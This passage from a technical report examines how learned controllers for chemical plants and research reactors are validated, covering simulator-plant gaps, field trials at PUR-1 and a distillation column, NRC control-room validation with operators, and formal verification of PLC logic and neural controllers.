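Most plant data come from normal operation, and two models can agree there while disagreeing badly elsewhere. Reaction rates show how. A chemical reaction speeds up as it gets hotter, and a parameter called the activation energy determines by how much. Suppose two models of a reactor predict the same reaction rate at 120 °C, but one uses an activation energy of 80 kJ/mol and the other 100 kJ/mol. At temperature $T$ in kelvin, the ratio of their rates is

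$$\exp\left[\frac{20{,}000}{8.314}\left(\frac{1}{393.15} - \frac{1}{T}\right)\right].$$

In this example, which uses invented activation energies, the two models' predicted reaction rates differ by about 3% at 122 °C, a difference that measurement noise could easily hide. At 175 °C, where the Tennessee Eastman reactor would trip, the second model predicts more than twice the rate of the first. Years of records from between 118 and 122 °C might never be enough to tell which model is right, and the wrong one could badly underestimate how fast the reactor overheats.

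Good control makes the records even less informative, because the control loops keep the plant from moving far enough to reveal its behaviour. An accident may also involve physics that plays no part in normal operation, such as liquid boiling in a pipe or a relief valve discharging a mixture of gas and liquid, and normal data can't test the parts of the simulator that model it.

Few owners would push a working plant into such conditions to collect data. In a plan for the PUR-1 project, Chatzidakis (2023) lists startup, power changes, irradiation experiments and shutdown as normal states. The plan is to simulate the abnormal states, and even that is marked as tentative. Engineers can narrow this gap with laboratory experiments, scaled-down test equipment and records of past trips. Comparing a fast simulator with a more detailed one is also worthwhile, although agreement may mean only that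 both leave out the same thing.

### Two controllers on real equipment

Yokogawa, a Japanese company that makes control systems, says it tested a learned controller on a training rig in 2019 and on a plant simulator in 2020. In 2022 the controller ran part of a distillation column for 35 days at a chemical plant that now belongs to ENEOS Materials. With fallback procedures in place, it set valves that operators had previously adjusted by hand. The plant has kept using the controller since the test.

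The 35-day test showed that the controller could cope with whatever gap existed between its simulator and this column under the conditions of those weeks, but it did not measure that gap. A controller can succeed with a poor simulator if its feedback corrects the errors or if nothing difficult happens. Its continued use is more informative in one respect, because it exposes the controller to changing seasons, fouling and maintenance, which a five-week test largely misses. However, Yokogawa sells the product, and companies have little reason to publicise trials that go badly.

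The PUR-1 test was more cautious. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 2026) describes how software adjusted the reactor's power from another state, first with a conventional control loop and then with a model trained by reinforcement learning. The software corrected small fluctuations in power, and nobody at the reactor had to move a rod by hand. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) similarly describes the three linked sites, with computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a cloud service in Virginia.

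The twin could act on the reactor only through the extra rod mentioned earlier, which contains indium foil and changes the chain reaction slightly as it moves through the water. According to Theos and colleagues, the twin can't send commands to the reactor's own control system, which passes data out through a one-way link. That system could still shut the reactor down at any time. The vendor's brochure, Curtiss-Wright's *Digital Control System Purdue University*, describes an automatic shutdown if certain readings exceed their limits.

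The test therefore showed that the whole chain of sensors, network, software and rod worked together on a live reactor, which a simulation can't show. But a controller that makes small corrections with a weak rod has little opportunity to cause or prevent an accident. Neither account gives the length of the test, the size of the fluctuations or a comparison between the learned controller and the conventional loop. The headline phrase "autonomous power control" is accurate for this narrow task, but it isn't evidence that software can run a reactor through an upset.

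### What a gradual move to the plant adds

The usual steps between a simulator and full control narrow the gap. Hardware-in-the-loop testing removes some of it, notably timing errors, before the plant is involved. PUR-1's twin has one second to receive data, calculate and present the result. An encrypted connection took about 390 milliseconds of that, and the three-dimensional flux map then sometimes missed the deadline. The calculation was fast enough, but drawing the map took too long. A trial that stops the simulated clock while the software works would not have revealed this delay. However, the chemistry or reactor physics in a hardware-in-the-loop test still comes from the model, so the test would not detect a wrong reaction rate.

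Running the software in an advisory role, with operators still in charge, tests the model itself, because the software can record a prediction every hour and compare it with what the plant then does. The growth formula can be used to calculate a lower bound on $\delta$ from each error. With the earlier value of $L$, a prediction that starts from the right state and is 2.6 kPa wrong after an hour proves that the model's and plant's rates differed by at least 2 kPa per hour at some point during that hour. A long series of accurate predictions gives good reason to trust the model in similar conditions, but it can't prove that $\delta$ is small in conditions that did not occur.

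In a staged release, the owner gives the controller a little authority, such as one column or one weak rod, and extends it as the simulator's predictions prove accurate. The gap between simulator and plant then matters less, because an action based on a wrong prediction can do only limited damage. Startups and planned shutdowns are particularly useful at this stage because they take the plant through temperatures and flows it never reaches in steady operation. Unplanned upsets are also useful if engineers run the simulator from the plant's state just before the upset and compare its prediction with the record. They should set the model's parameters before looking at that record, because they could make almost any simulator reproduce a past accident if it had enough adjustable parameters.

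## What tests with operators in a simulated control room measure

A control-room trial tests a controller together with its operators, displays and procedures, so its result reflects how they perform together. It suits questions such as whether two people can handle the night shift or whether an operator can tell what the controller is doing. It is a poor test of the controller alone, because a good crew can get good results despite a bad controller. It also provides only limited evidence that operators will make up for whatever the controller gets wrong.

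### From scenario to score

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a model test procedure, called integrated system validation, in NUREG-0711, its guidance for reviewing how well a nuclear plant's design suits the people who run it. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) sets out methods and review criteria for the test, and *Human Factors Integrated System Validation in the Nuclear Power Plant* (Ming, Yu and Deng) places it among the final stages of human factors work. By then, engineers should have fixed every significant problem they found by checking the displays against guidelines. The NRC expects a validation when a change to the plant alters the operators' tasks, as an autonomous controller would.

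Suppose a plant owner wants to test a controller that manages reactor pressure. The test team decides to make one pressure sensor drift downwards, so that the controller lets the real pressure climb. Nobody who helped design the system may be on the team. The team must write down the scenarios, measures and pass marks beforehand, and the NRC rejects a submission that only promises to work them out later.

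The participants should be licensed operators, not instructors or engineers, and should vary in experience and age as the plant's real operators do. The NRC rules out members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations and crews picked because they are good. The trial should cover the smallest permitted crew, the normal crew, the largest crew and a shift change.

The simulated control room has to match the real one closely, including its noise, lighting and delays. It must also include displays that no scenario needs, because a neighbouring control can affect how people use the one being tested. An owner can meet these requirements with a simulator built to the American standard for operator training, though its plant model may be wrong in severe upsets.

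During the run, the team takes measurements at several levels:

| What the team measures | In the invented example |
|---|---|
| Plant performance | The highest real pressure |
| Main tasks | Whether the crew notices that two pressure readings disagree, and how soon it takes over from the controller |
| Display tasks | The time it takes to find the second reading |
| Situation awareness | How closely the crew's idea of the pressure matches the real pressure |
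| Workload | The crew's ratings of mental effort and time pressure |

The team also notes necessary actions the crew left out and wrong actions it took. The team uses some measures to decide whether the design passes and others only to help explain the result. If the plant would trip 15 minutes after the sensor began to drift, for example, the pass mark might be a takeover within 10 minutes. The team can also base a pass mark on the performance of an existing control room or on expert judgement.

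*Development of a Tool Kit for Integrated System Validation* describes the NRC's criteria for this procedure as so general that they often confuse analysts in the industry, and the process as long and labour-intensive. The time and labour required help explain why published experiments usually involve small groups, short sessions and students.

### Four kinds of support in a formaldehyde plant

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested 92 people on a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and the average age was 25. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23. The first group had an unranked alarm list and paper procedures. The second also had paper procedures, but its alarms were ranked by importance. The third had ranked alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had these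 and an AI aid, which detected the fault early, described its likely consequences and gave a shortened list of steps suited to the situation.

The AI aid only gave advice, so this was not a test of an autonomous controller. The test is still relevant because in every scenario automatic equipment failed and a person had to take over. In the easiest scenario, the automatic pressure control of the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the next, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the backup started slowly. In the hardest, a temperature controller failed and set off a flood of alarms. Only a worker out in the plant could repair the cooling water system, so the participant had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating.

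Each participant had an hour of training and then spent an hour on the three scenarios. The researchers analysed the data of 87 people. They reported success rates not as raw counts but as estimates from two statistical models, a Bayesian network and a logistic regression:

| Scenario | Statistical model | Unranked alarms, paper | Ranked alarms, paper | Ranked alarms, screen | Ranked alarms, screen, AI aid |
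|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | Bayesian network | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| | Logistic regression | 94% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Nitrogen supply fails | Bayesian network | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| | Logistic regression | 79% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Temperature control fails, alarm flood | Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| | Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

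The two models rank the groups differently in the hardest scenario. The group with the AI aid did worse than both other groups with ranked alarms according to the Bayesian network, but did best according to the logistic regression. This is probably because the regression has a single coefficient for the group number, which pushes its estimates towards a steady rise or fall from the first group to the last. The Bayesian network can follow ups and downs between the groups, so its ranking is probably closer to what happened. However, each group had just over 20 people, which is too few to be confident in either ranking.

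In the two easier scenarios, people who had the AI aid reacted and recovered much faster than people who had only on-screen procedures, and the differences were far too large to be due to chance. But the aid did not significantly change the share of people who failed in any scenario, and it made almost no measurable difference during the alarm flood.

Ranking the alarms seemed to reduce failures in the alarm flood (p = 0.034). But the study's tables contain 96 such comparisons, and about five would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the four kinds of support were equally good (this calculation is not in the study). The result is plausible, since ranking should help most when there are many alarms, but it needs to be replicated.

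Reaction time was not useful for predicting who would fail in either statistical model. A design that does nothing to prevent accidents could therefore pass a trial that scores crews mainly on how quickly they respond. The number of alarms was one of the best predictors, but participants who are losing control set off more alarms, so the count is partly a measure of the failure itself.

Situation awareness is also hard to measure. The researchers asked questions about the plant at three points in each scenario, and participants rated their own understanding on a questionnaire. The self-ratings helped predict failure, but the statistical procedure dropped the scores from the questions asked during the run. People normally fill in such questionnaires afterwards, and someone who has just watched a reactor overheat is likely to give a low rating. The self-ratings may therefore be as much a result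 of the failure as an explanation for it.

### Students on a reactor simulator

A group at Tsinghua University in Beijing has run smaller experiments on simulators of the HTR-PM, a gas-cooled reactor. In *AutoGraph*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared six graduate students with software that clicks through the control-room screens by itself. In each of 29 steps, the students had to find a reading and check it against a given value. The researchers rewarded the fastest student to create the pressure of an emergency.

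The software was faster in every scenario, which shows that it can navigate the screens quickly, but nobody had to diagnose a fault or choose an action. The students left out no steps, perhaps because they ticked off each one on a card. They made two errors, both while checking a pressure of 7018684.0 Pa. Other steps gave pressures in shorter forms, such as 13.86 MPa, so the long number may have caused the errors. The researchers' method put the chance of an error on this step at 0.8%, but two of the six students got it wrong, if each student did it once. The researchers singled out this step because of the errors, so the comparison is biased against their method, but it still shows how uncertain calculated rates of human error can be.

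Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, tested an AI assistant that estimates an operator's workload and chance of error. If the estimated risk is high, a "safety gate" is meant to restrict the assistant to suggestions that a person must approve. The experiment used reactor shutdown procedures and three graduate students, although the paper later mentions six participants. The results cover workload, paths through the screens and the time people need. They include no case in which the gate stopped an unsafe recommendation, although the abstract claims that the system can constrain such recommendations.

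Of these studies, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ATIM*, came closest to testing working operators. They compared students with an "operator group" of experienced users, and both groups again checked readings on a screen. The researchers wanted to predict how long a check takes, so they analysed only the 567 checks that people completed successfully. The results therefore can't show how often an experienced operator makes a mistake, let alone how often one would miss a controller's mistake.

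None of these experiments had licensed operators supervise an autonomous controller through an upset. Tests with the students could not validate a control room under the NRC's criteria. The students are reasonable participants for an early comparison of two displays, because a label that confuses a student may well confuse an operator. Their failure rates are a much weaker guide to how operators would perform, since an experienced crew might have handled the alarm flood far better.

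### What a control-room trial can establish

Even a small trial can prove that a design problem exists. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a participant who meant to press the button that closes a display but pressed the emergency shutdown button instead. Both buttons were blue. The designers had already changed the colour of the shutdown button once, after an earlier mix-up. One such slip is enough to justify a redesign, however often it would happen in practice.

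The same experiment exposed weaknesses in the procedures. Some called for an action followed by a wait but did not give the waiting time, and participants under pressure were tempted to act again at once. Others required switching to a second procedure halfway through. An engineer could find such faults by reading carefully, but they are easy to overlook without time pressure and alarms.

Trials with operators are particularly good at revealing misunderstandings between people and automation. Several participants did not notice the AI aid's suggestion straight away, and some skipped essential steps in it. Many preferred the ordinary procedures, and a few turned to the aid only when they saw they had no time for the full procedure. Participants who tried to follow both sometimes found that the two seemed to conflict, and stopped using the aid. A software-only trial could not have shown these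 problems, because the advice itself may have been sound.

During the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, and none of them managed to. A safety argument that assumed operators would ignore the other alarms would have failed this test. The NRC intends this kind of test when it asks owners to check the human actions that their risk calculations depend on.

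A trial can also show whether the crew is large enough. In the shutdown study, the software estimated that one operator had the highest possible mental load and time pressure, while two colleagues had much less time pressure. Three students are too few to settle a staffing plan, but such a result would help an owner see where to look for problems. The NRC also wants the workload to be high enough to keep people alert. This is harder to test with an autonomous controller, because boredom develops more slowly than overload, and a session of an hour or two may end before boredom sets in.

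### Why a pass is weak evidence about the controller

These tests usually involve too few crews to support a useful reliability claim. If 23 people supervised a controller and none of them failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability would be 12%, by the zero-failure rule. For six people it would be 39%, and for three it would be 63%. A crew of four counts as one result because its members share information and decisions. Several scenarios with the same crew aren't fully independent results either.

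These bounds apply to the combination of people and controller in the chosen scenario. The controller itself runs for very little time in these tests. If 23 crews each supervised it for an hour without a failure, that would support a claim of no more than one failure in about eight hours. Adding crews also takes a lot of work. In the *AutoGraph* experiment, each session lasted 20 to 40 minutes and took the researchers nearly eight hours to process manually.

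Participants also know that something is about to go wrong. In the formaldehyde experiment, the fault began 60 seconds after the start of each scenario. Participants will watch the screens more closely than a real operator who may have seen the controller work properly for a year, so the trial probably overestimates how quickly people would notice a failure in service. Test teams can include long uneventful periods or sessions without any fault, but reproducing a year of uneventful shifts is impractical.

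The scenarios come from people who know the plant and its possible accidents. The NRC asks for normal operation, upsets, accidents the plant was designed to handle, and some that go beyond those. This selection is good for testing displays and procedures, but a learned controller may fail under an ordinary combination of conditions that no accident analyst would have picked, as GLM-5.2 did in a scenario that needed no action.

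Software could widen the choice of scenarios. According to Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*, Nuclearn and GSE Solutions announced in October 2026 that they would let instructors write scenarios in ordinary language and would use simulators to explore large numbers of them. The vendors' announcement gave no trial results. The software would also do little about the shortage of crews, since people can't work through thousands of scenarios.

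The most misleading result is a pass that depended on operators correcting the controller. Suppose the controller slowly lets a vessel fill, and an operator notices and lowers the setpoint. The level stays within its limits, the crew reports a normal workload, and the run counts as a success. If the team records only the crew's errors and the state of the plant, the results will omit the controller's mistake, and they will omit more such mistakes when the operators are better at catching them.

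In a simulator, unlike in a real plant, the team can save the state of the plant just before each correction an operator makes, then run the controller on from there without the operator. If the vessel overflows, the team has found a controller failure in a run that the crew passed. The team needs a log of every human action for this, including small ones that the participants may not remember. Each rerun is a simulation trial and has the limits of such trials.

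### Whether the operator makes up for an unproven controller

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made the classic argument against relying on an operator to step in when the controller fails, as an owner might do instead of requiring proof that the controller works. She argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with the human operator instead of eliminating them. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to watch the system and take control when it fails. She also argued that the operator's contribution may become more crucial as control systems become more advanced.

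Both remaining jobs are difficult, partly because of the automation. It is hard to stay attentive to a screen on which almost nothing happens. Skills also fade without practice, and operators get less of it when they no longer control the plant. An operator who has been adjusting the plant all morning knows which valve has been sluggish and which temperature has been creeping up, while one who has only been watching may have to work this out after the alarm. The situations the controller can't handle are also likely to be unusual, so the operator has to deal with the hardest cases with little preparation.

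Bainbridge's paper discusses ways to reduce these problems while operators remain responsible for abnormal conditions, and the possibility of keeping them involved in decisions as the plant runs. It does not conclude that plants should do without automation. Nearly thirty years later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three fields to look for where the ironies persist. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *InSight-R* that people still design, configure and maintain an "unmanned" plant, so removing the operators would not remove human error.

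The owner's argument depends on the chance that the controller and the operator both fail:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{controller fails}) \times P(\text{operator fails} \mid \text{controller has failed}).$$

The vertical bar means "given that". The operator's usual error rate is correct for the last factor only if the operator is no more likely to fail when the controller does, and there are good reasons to expect a higher failure rate in those cases.

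The formaldehyde experiment gives some idea of how large the difference can be. With the AI aid, by the Bayesian network's estimates, about 2% of people failed when the tank's pressure control broke down, but 69% failed in the alarm flood. Suppose that 95% of upsets at an invented plant are like the easy scenario and 5% are like the alarm flood. The operator's average failure rate is then

$$0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.69 \approx 0.054.$$

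Suppose also that the controller handles all the easy upsets but fails in a fifth of the hard ones, so that it fails in 1% of all upsets. Because these failures all occur in hard upsets, where the operator's failure rate is 69%, both fail in about one upset in 145. If the owner instead multiplied 1% by the operator's average failure rate, the result would be about one upset in 1,900, which understates the rate by a factor of 13. Professional operators would probably do better than the participants did, but the calculation would still be wrong if they found the same upsets hard.

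The controller and the operator can be misled by the same faulty instrument, as well as find the same situations difficult. If both rely on a faulty pressure reading, the operator has no reason to object when the controller acts on it. The controller can also use up the time that the operator needs. In the *OperAItor* trials, the agent that mishandled the leaking drum roughly halved the time before the trip. An operator who took over from that agent would have had less time, and a plant in worse condition, than one who had been in charge from the start.

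Operators may also trust the controller too much. The formaldehyde experiment mostly shows the opposite, since many people ignored sound advice. But it compared kinds of support, not good advice with bad, so it can't show how many people would have followed a wrong suggestion. To measure this, researchers would have to let participants get used to a reliable aid and then have it give wrong advice without warning.

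A serious reply to Bainbridge is that people also save plants in situations that nobody planned for. *The ironies of human factors (2025)* argues that specialists tend to regard variation in how people work as a liability, when procedures, training and automation would hardly work without it. Some accidents support this. In June 1985, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost all the water supply to its steam generators, which was not among the accidents it was designed for. An operator had pressed the wrong buttons and shut off the backup supply, and both backup pumps then tripped. His colleagues went to the pumps, restarted them by hand and restored the water.

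The formaldehyde experiment offers weaker support. Some participants with unranked alarms began with the wrong procedure, saw that it wasn't working and went back to find the right one. By either model, at least 94% of people also managed to take over when the tank's pressure control failed. These faults had written procedures, so the results are evidence of recovery from a known problem more than of improvisation.

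An operator can add protection that no designer thought to provide, and it would be foolish to remove that protection just because it is hard to quantify. But successful rescues alone don't show how often operators succeed, because that requires counting every case in which a rescue was needed. The crew at Davis-Besse also ran their plant every day, and operators who had spent ten years watching an autonomous controller might know their equipment less well.

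Control-room trials could directly measure how often operators fail to step in soon enough after a controller failure. Falsification and long simulation trials produce recorded failures of the actual controller. A test team could replay these to crews of licensed operators, mixed with long runs in which the controller does nothing wrong, and count how often the crews step in soon enough. Using real failures would also be fair to the operators, because some controller faults may be obvious to a person, such as opening a drain on a vessel that is already nearly empty. If 29 crews all caught the failures, the result would support a failure rate of no more than one in ten for failures of that kind. That limit matches HSE's usual assumption about operators and is about the lowest that a trial of affordable size could establish.

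## What formal verification proves about a controller

Simulation and control-room trials cover only the runs that took place. Formal verification proves mathematically that every behaviour of a model satisfies a specification, including behaviours nobody has simulated. It works well for the on/off logic in shutdown systems, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, uses it for that purpose. It is much harder to apply to a learned controller that runs a chemical plant.

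A formal proof about a controller needs a model, a specification and an argument. The model describes the controller, and often the plant, precisely enough for calculation. The specification states what must always or never happen. The argument must show that every behaviour of the model meets the specification, without running them one at a time. Even a faultless argument is of little use if the model is wrong or the specification leaves out the hazard.

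Fernández Adiego calculates in *Formal verification of critical PLC programs and neural network controllers at CERN* that a program with just four 16-bit inputs has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ input combinations, so testing every combination is as impractical for a control program as it is for a plant.

### Model checking of control logic

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that runs much of a plant's on/off logic. It repeats a short cycle called a scan, in which it reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. Some values carry over from one scan to the next, so the program has memory.

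Model checking examines every state that such a program can enter. In an invented example, a PLC controls the pump that fills a tank. Its inputs are a start button and a high-level switch, and it remembers whether the pump is on. At each scan it applies this rule:

$$\text{pump on} = (\text{start pressed or pump already on}) \text{ and level not high}.$$

The specification requires the pump to be off at the end of any scan in which the level is high. The checker begins with the pump off and applies the rule to all four combinations of the two inputs. One combination turns the pump on, which is a new state, so the checker tries all four combinations from there too. No further states appear, and none of the eight results breaks the specification. These eight calculations therefore cover runs of any length, with the inputs in any order.

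Now suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets:

$$\text{pump on} = \text{start pressed or } (\text{pump already on and level not high}).$$

The checker finds that pressing start turns the pump on even when the tank is full. It returns this sequence of inputs as a counterexample, which the programmer can replay. A tester who never pressed start with a full tank would have missed the error.

The number of possible states doubles with every stored bit. Twenty bits give about a million states, and 60 bits give about 10¹⁸. Many checkers therefore represent a large group of states with a single logical formula and process the whole group at once.

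Bounded model checking is a quicker method that looks for a violation within a fixed number of scans. It is good at finding errors, but if it finds none in 50 scans, it has proved nothing about the 51st. CERN's verification tool uses bounded checking by default, according to *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), which presents a successor to it. To cover all scans, a checker can use induction, which shows that the specification holds in the initial scans and that whenever it has held for a certain number of scans in a row, it also holds in the next.

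A proof by induction can fail on a safe program because it may start from states that satisfy the specification but the program can never enter. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3*, report two safe programs on which their verifier, ESBMC-PLC, reached no verdict. A different checker, nuXmv, proved both safe, so an "unknown" result is not evidence of a fault.

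### PLC programs at CERN

CERN has more than 3,000 PLCs that control or protect its equipment, including cooling systems, cryogenic plants and systems that protect people from the beam. Its engineers developed PLCverif, a tool that translates a PLC program into a model and runs a model checker on it. CERN first released the tool internally in 2019 and made it open source in September 2020 (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, 2022, *PLCverif*). An engineer can state a requirement in nearly ordinary language, such as "If Output1 is false, then Output2 is true", and the tool turns it into a logical formula.

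*ESBMC-PLC+* reports that PLCverif found hidden safety violations in a protection system of the SPS accelerator after the program had passed manual review. This is good evidence that the method finds faults people miss, especially because the report comes from the developers of a competing tool. One case does not show how often verification would find faults that thorough testing would miss.

CERN also verifies programs for other organisations. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes one such project for a safety-critical installation at GSI, an accelerator laboratory in Darmstadt. The program depended on timing and contained protected components, which manufacturers supply without readable code. The verifiers had to model these components, so their result also depends on those models being accurate.

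The safety standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 recommend formal methods, but *Working Together for Safer Systems*, by Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, says that verification is not yet common in the process industry, mainly because it is complex and needs specialists. Fernández Adiego recommends it where a failure would cost more than the verification. He accepts that reviews and tests normally find most faults, but argues that they miss unusual combinations.

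### Reachable sets for continuous variables

A temperature can take infinitely many values, so a checker can't list them as it lists the states of a pump. Engineers instead compute the reachable set, which contains every state the modelled plant can enter from given starting states under the permitted disturbances.

In another invented example, a reactor's temperature differs from its setpoint by $x$ kelvin. A control loop pulls the temperature back, while a disturbance $w$ pushes it up or down by at most 2 K per hour:

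$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -0.5x + w, \qquad -2 \le w \le 2.$$

Suppose the reactor starts within 1 K of its setpoint. The temperature climbs highest if $w$ stays at 2 the whole time and falls lowest if $w$ stays at −2. Solving the equation for these two cases gives the whole reachable set:

| Hours | Reachable deviation, K |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 to 1.00 |
| 1 | −2.18 to 2.18 |
| 2 | −2.90 to 2.90 |
| 6 | −3.85 to 3.85 |
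| 12 | −3.99 to 3.99 |

These ranges hold for every permitted disturbance, including one that keeps changing direction.

Most plants have several interacting variables and no such simple solution, so a tool works in small time steps. It encloses the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box. It then calculates how far the plant's state could move during the step and encloses all the results in a new box, which becomes the starting set for the next step. The tool also has to cover the time within each step, because the plant could cross a limit and come back before the step ends.

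Each box must contain every state the plant can reach, but it usually also contains some that the plant can't reach. If the boxes never touch the unsafe region, the modelled plant is safe for the period covered. If one does touch it, the analysis doesn't show whether the modelled plant can reach the unsafe region or whether only the extra space in the box overlaps it.

This extra space can grow quickly. Suppose two variables oscillate so that each step turns a square of states by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the turned square has twice its area. Repeating this for ten steps gives a box with 1,024 times the area of the original square, although the true set has not grown. Closer-fitting shapes and shorter steps reduce the excess but take more computing time.

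### A barrier certificate, worked through

The reachable set in the temperature example keeps growing towards 4 K, so computing more hours would never prove that the deviation stays within 4 K for ever. A barrier certificate can prove it without following the plant through time. It is a function $B$ of the state that meets three conditions:

- $B$ is zero or negative at every permitted starting state.
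- $B$ is positive at every unsafe state.
- No permitted disturbance can make $B$ go from zero or below to a positive value.

Suppose that a deviation of more than 4 K is unsafe. The function $B = x^2 - 16$ meets the first two conditions, because it is negative within 4 K, zero at exactly 4 K and positive beyond. The third condition depends on how fast $B$ changes:

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = 2x\,\frac{dx}{dt} = -x^2 + 2xw \le -x^2 + 4|x| = |x|\,(4 - |x|).$$

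The inequality assumes the worst case, in which the disturbance acts at full strength in the direction of the existing deviation. The final expression is zero at 4 K and negative beyond it. $B$ therefore cannot become positive, because it would have to increase in a region where it can only decrease, so a plant that starts within 4 K always stays within 4 K.

Simulations with random noise would greatly understate how far the temperature can go. If a simulator draws a new value of $w$ every minute, evenly spread between −2 and 2, the pushes mostly cancel out and the deviation has a standard deviation of only about 0.15 K. The deviation would probably never exceed 1 K in a thousand simulated years. But a stuck valve that holds $w$ at 2 would take the reactor from its setpoint to a deviation of 3.8 K in six hours, and the proof covers this case even if no one has thought of it.

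The theorem does not cover a disturbance of 3 K per hour. If $w$ stays at 3, the temperature deviation passes 4 K after about 2.2 hours and approaches 6 K. The theorem is still correct, but it no longer applies to this reactor. It depends just as much on the coefficient 0.5, the plant's recovery rate. If fouling halved that rate, a disturbance of 2 K per hour could push the deviation towards 8 K. Such errors in the plant model affect a proof as they affect a simulation.

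Finding $B$ is usually the difficult part. Engineers can guess a form, such as a polynomial, and have an optimizer look for coefficients that satisfy the conditions. Checking a candidate is a separate and often easier calculation, so they don't need to trust the optimizer that proposed it. If the search finds no certificate, the plant may still be safe.

### A neural controller and its plant

CERN has also applied formal methods to a neural network for the cooling towers of the Large Hadron Collider. *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2023) and Fernández Adiego's slides discuss this study. The towers supply cold water to other equipment, and their controller has to keep the outlet water within strict temperature limits while using little energy. The network uses three temperatures to choose a fan speed and one of three modes: ventilation,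 showering or bypass. It makes these choices in place of a model predictive controller, and software translates the trained network into PLC code.

The researchers checked questions such as these:

- Can the network choose each of the three modes?
- Can it choose a fan speed outside the permitted range of 60% to 100% during ventilation?
- Can a higher temperature ever lead to a lower fan speed?
- Can a tiny change in a measurement switch the mode?

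One study compared ordinary testing with three formal verification tools: nnenum, PLCverif and Z3, a general theorem prover. nnenum handles neural networks efficiently but accepts only some network designs and fairly simple properties. Some of the questions examined concern clear faults, while others mainly help engineers understand the network.

All these questions concern the network's response to given measurements, not the water temperature over the following hours. A network could respond correctly to rising temperatures in every case and still leave the water too warm if the fans are too weak or the response comes too late. According to a CERN presentation on the study, the network had not yet been deployed.

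To prove a claim about the water temperature, a tool has to analyze the network together with a model of the plant. It starts with a set of plant states and computes the measurements the network could receive. It then passes this set of measurements through the network, layer by layer, to find all the actions the network could output. Finally, it computes the states the plant could reach under those actions before the network's next decision, and repeats the process from those states.

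A network with a single neuron shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose it sets the cooling $u$ from the temperature deviation $x$ by the rule

$$u = \max(0,\; 2x - 1),$$

and the deviation lies between 0 and 1 K. The cooling then lies between 0 and 1. A tool that keeps only these two ranges has to allow for a plant at 1 K with no cooling, which this network would never permit. The computed temperatures could then rise far above the real ones.

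If the tool treats deviations below and above 0.5 K separately, it keeps the exact rule, with no cooling in the first case and cooling of $2x - 1$ in the second. Each neuron that can switch on or off within the range may need such a split, and 30 such neurons could produce more than a billion cases. Practical tools avoid most of these splits by using shapes that preserve an approximate link between temperature and cooling.

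*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an emergency braking system. Researchers trained its controller by reinforcement learning and then verified it together with a model of the vehicle. The paper also cites the many verified neural controllers in ARCH-COMP, which tests both tools that prove safety and tools that search for failures. ARCH-COMP's problems with neural controllers have typically been small, with at most about a dozen state variables and networks of a few hundred neurons. By comparison, the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant has 50 state variables.

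### How the work grows with the system

Dividing the range of each variable into ten intervals gives 100 cells for two variables and 10⁵⁰ for 50, which is more than any computer could examine. Many tools avoid such a grid and can handle hundreds or even thousands of variables if the model is linear. But chemical plants are strongly nonlinear because reaction rates rise steeply with temperature, so the shapes used to enclose the plant's possible states need frequent splitting or become too large to be useful.

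Engineers can simplify verification by proving properties of one part of the plant at a time. A proof for a single reactor might assume that the feed temperature stays within 5 K of its target, and another proof might show that the feed heater keeps it there. Each proof is smaller than one for the whole plant. The engineers must still check that the assumptions match, which is difficult if a recycle stream makes each part depend on the other.

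A hybrid system combines continuous change with sudden switches, as a plant does when a valve opens at a set pressure. No algorithm can decide for every hybrid system whether it can reach an unsafe state. Even quite simple hybrid systems can simulate any computer program, so such an algorithm could also decide whether any given program will ever stop, which is known to be impossible. A proof for a particular plant may still be possible, but every general tool will sometimes return no answer or run for ever.

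### When the proved model is not the running program

Fernández Adiego explains in other slides that a test runs the real code, while formal verification examines a model of it. Software usually produces this model, and that software can contain errors.

In *K-ESBMC*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) found errors in their own verifier by comparing it with a separate program they wrote to execute ladder diagrams, a graphical PLC language based on relay circuits. The two agreed on ten of 13 benchmark programs. In the other three, the verifier had mishandled timers.

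One of these programs controls a stairwell light. When a sensor detects somebody, a timer keeps the light on for a while. The specification allows the light to be on only while the sensor is active or someone has switched it on with a button. The program breaks this rule as soon as the person leaves, because the timer is still running. But the verifier skipped the timer when it translated the diagram, so the light never came on in its model. It reported the program as safe, with a warning that it had not modeled part of the diagram.

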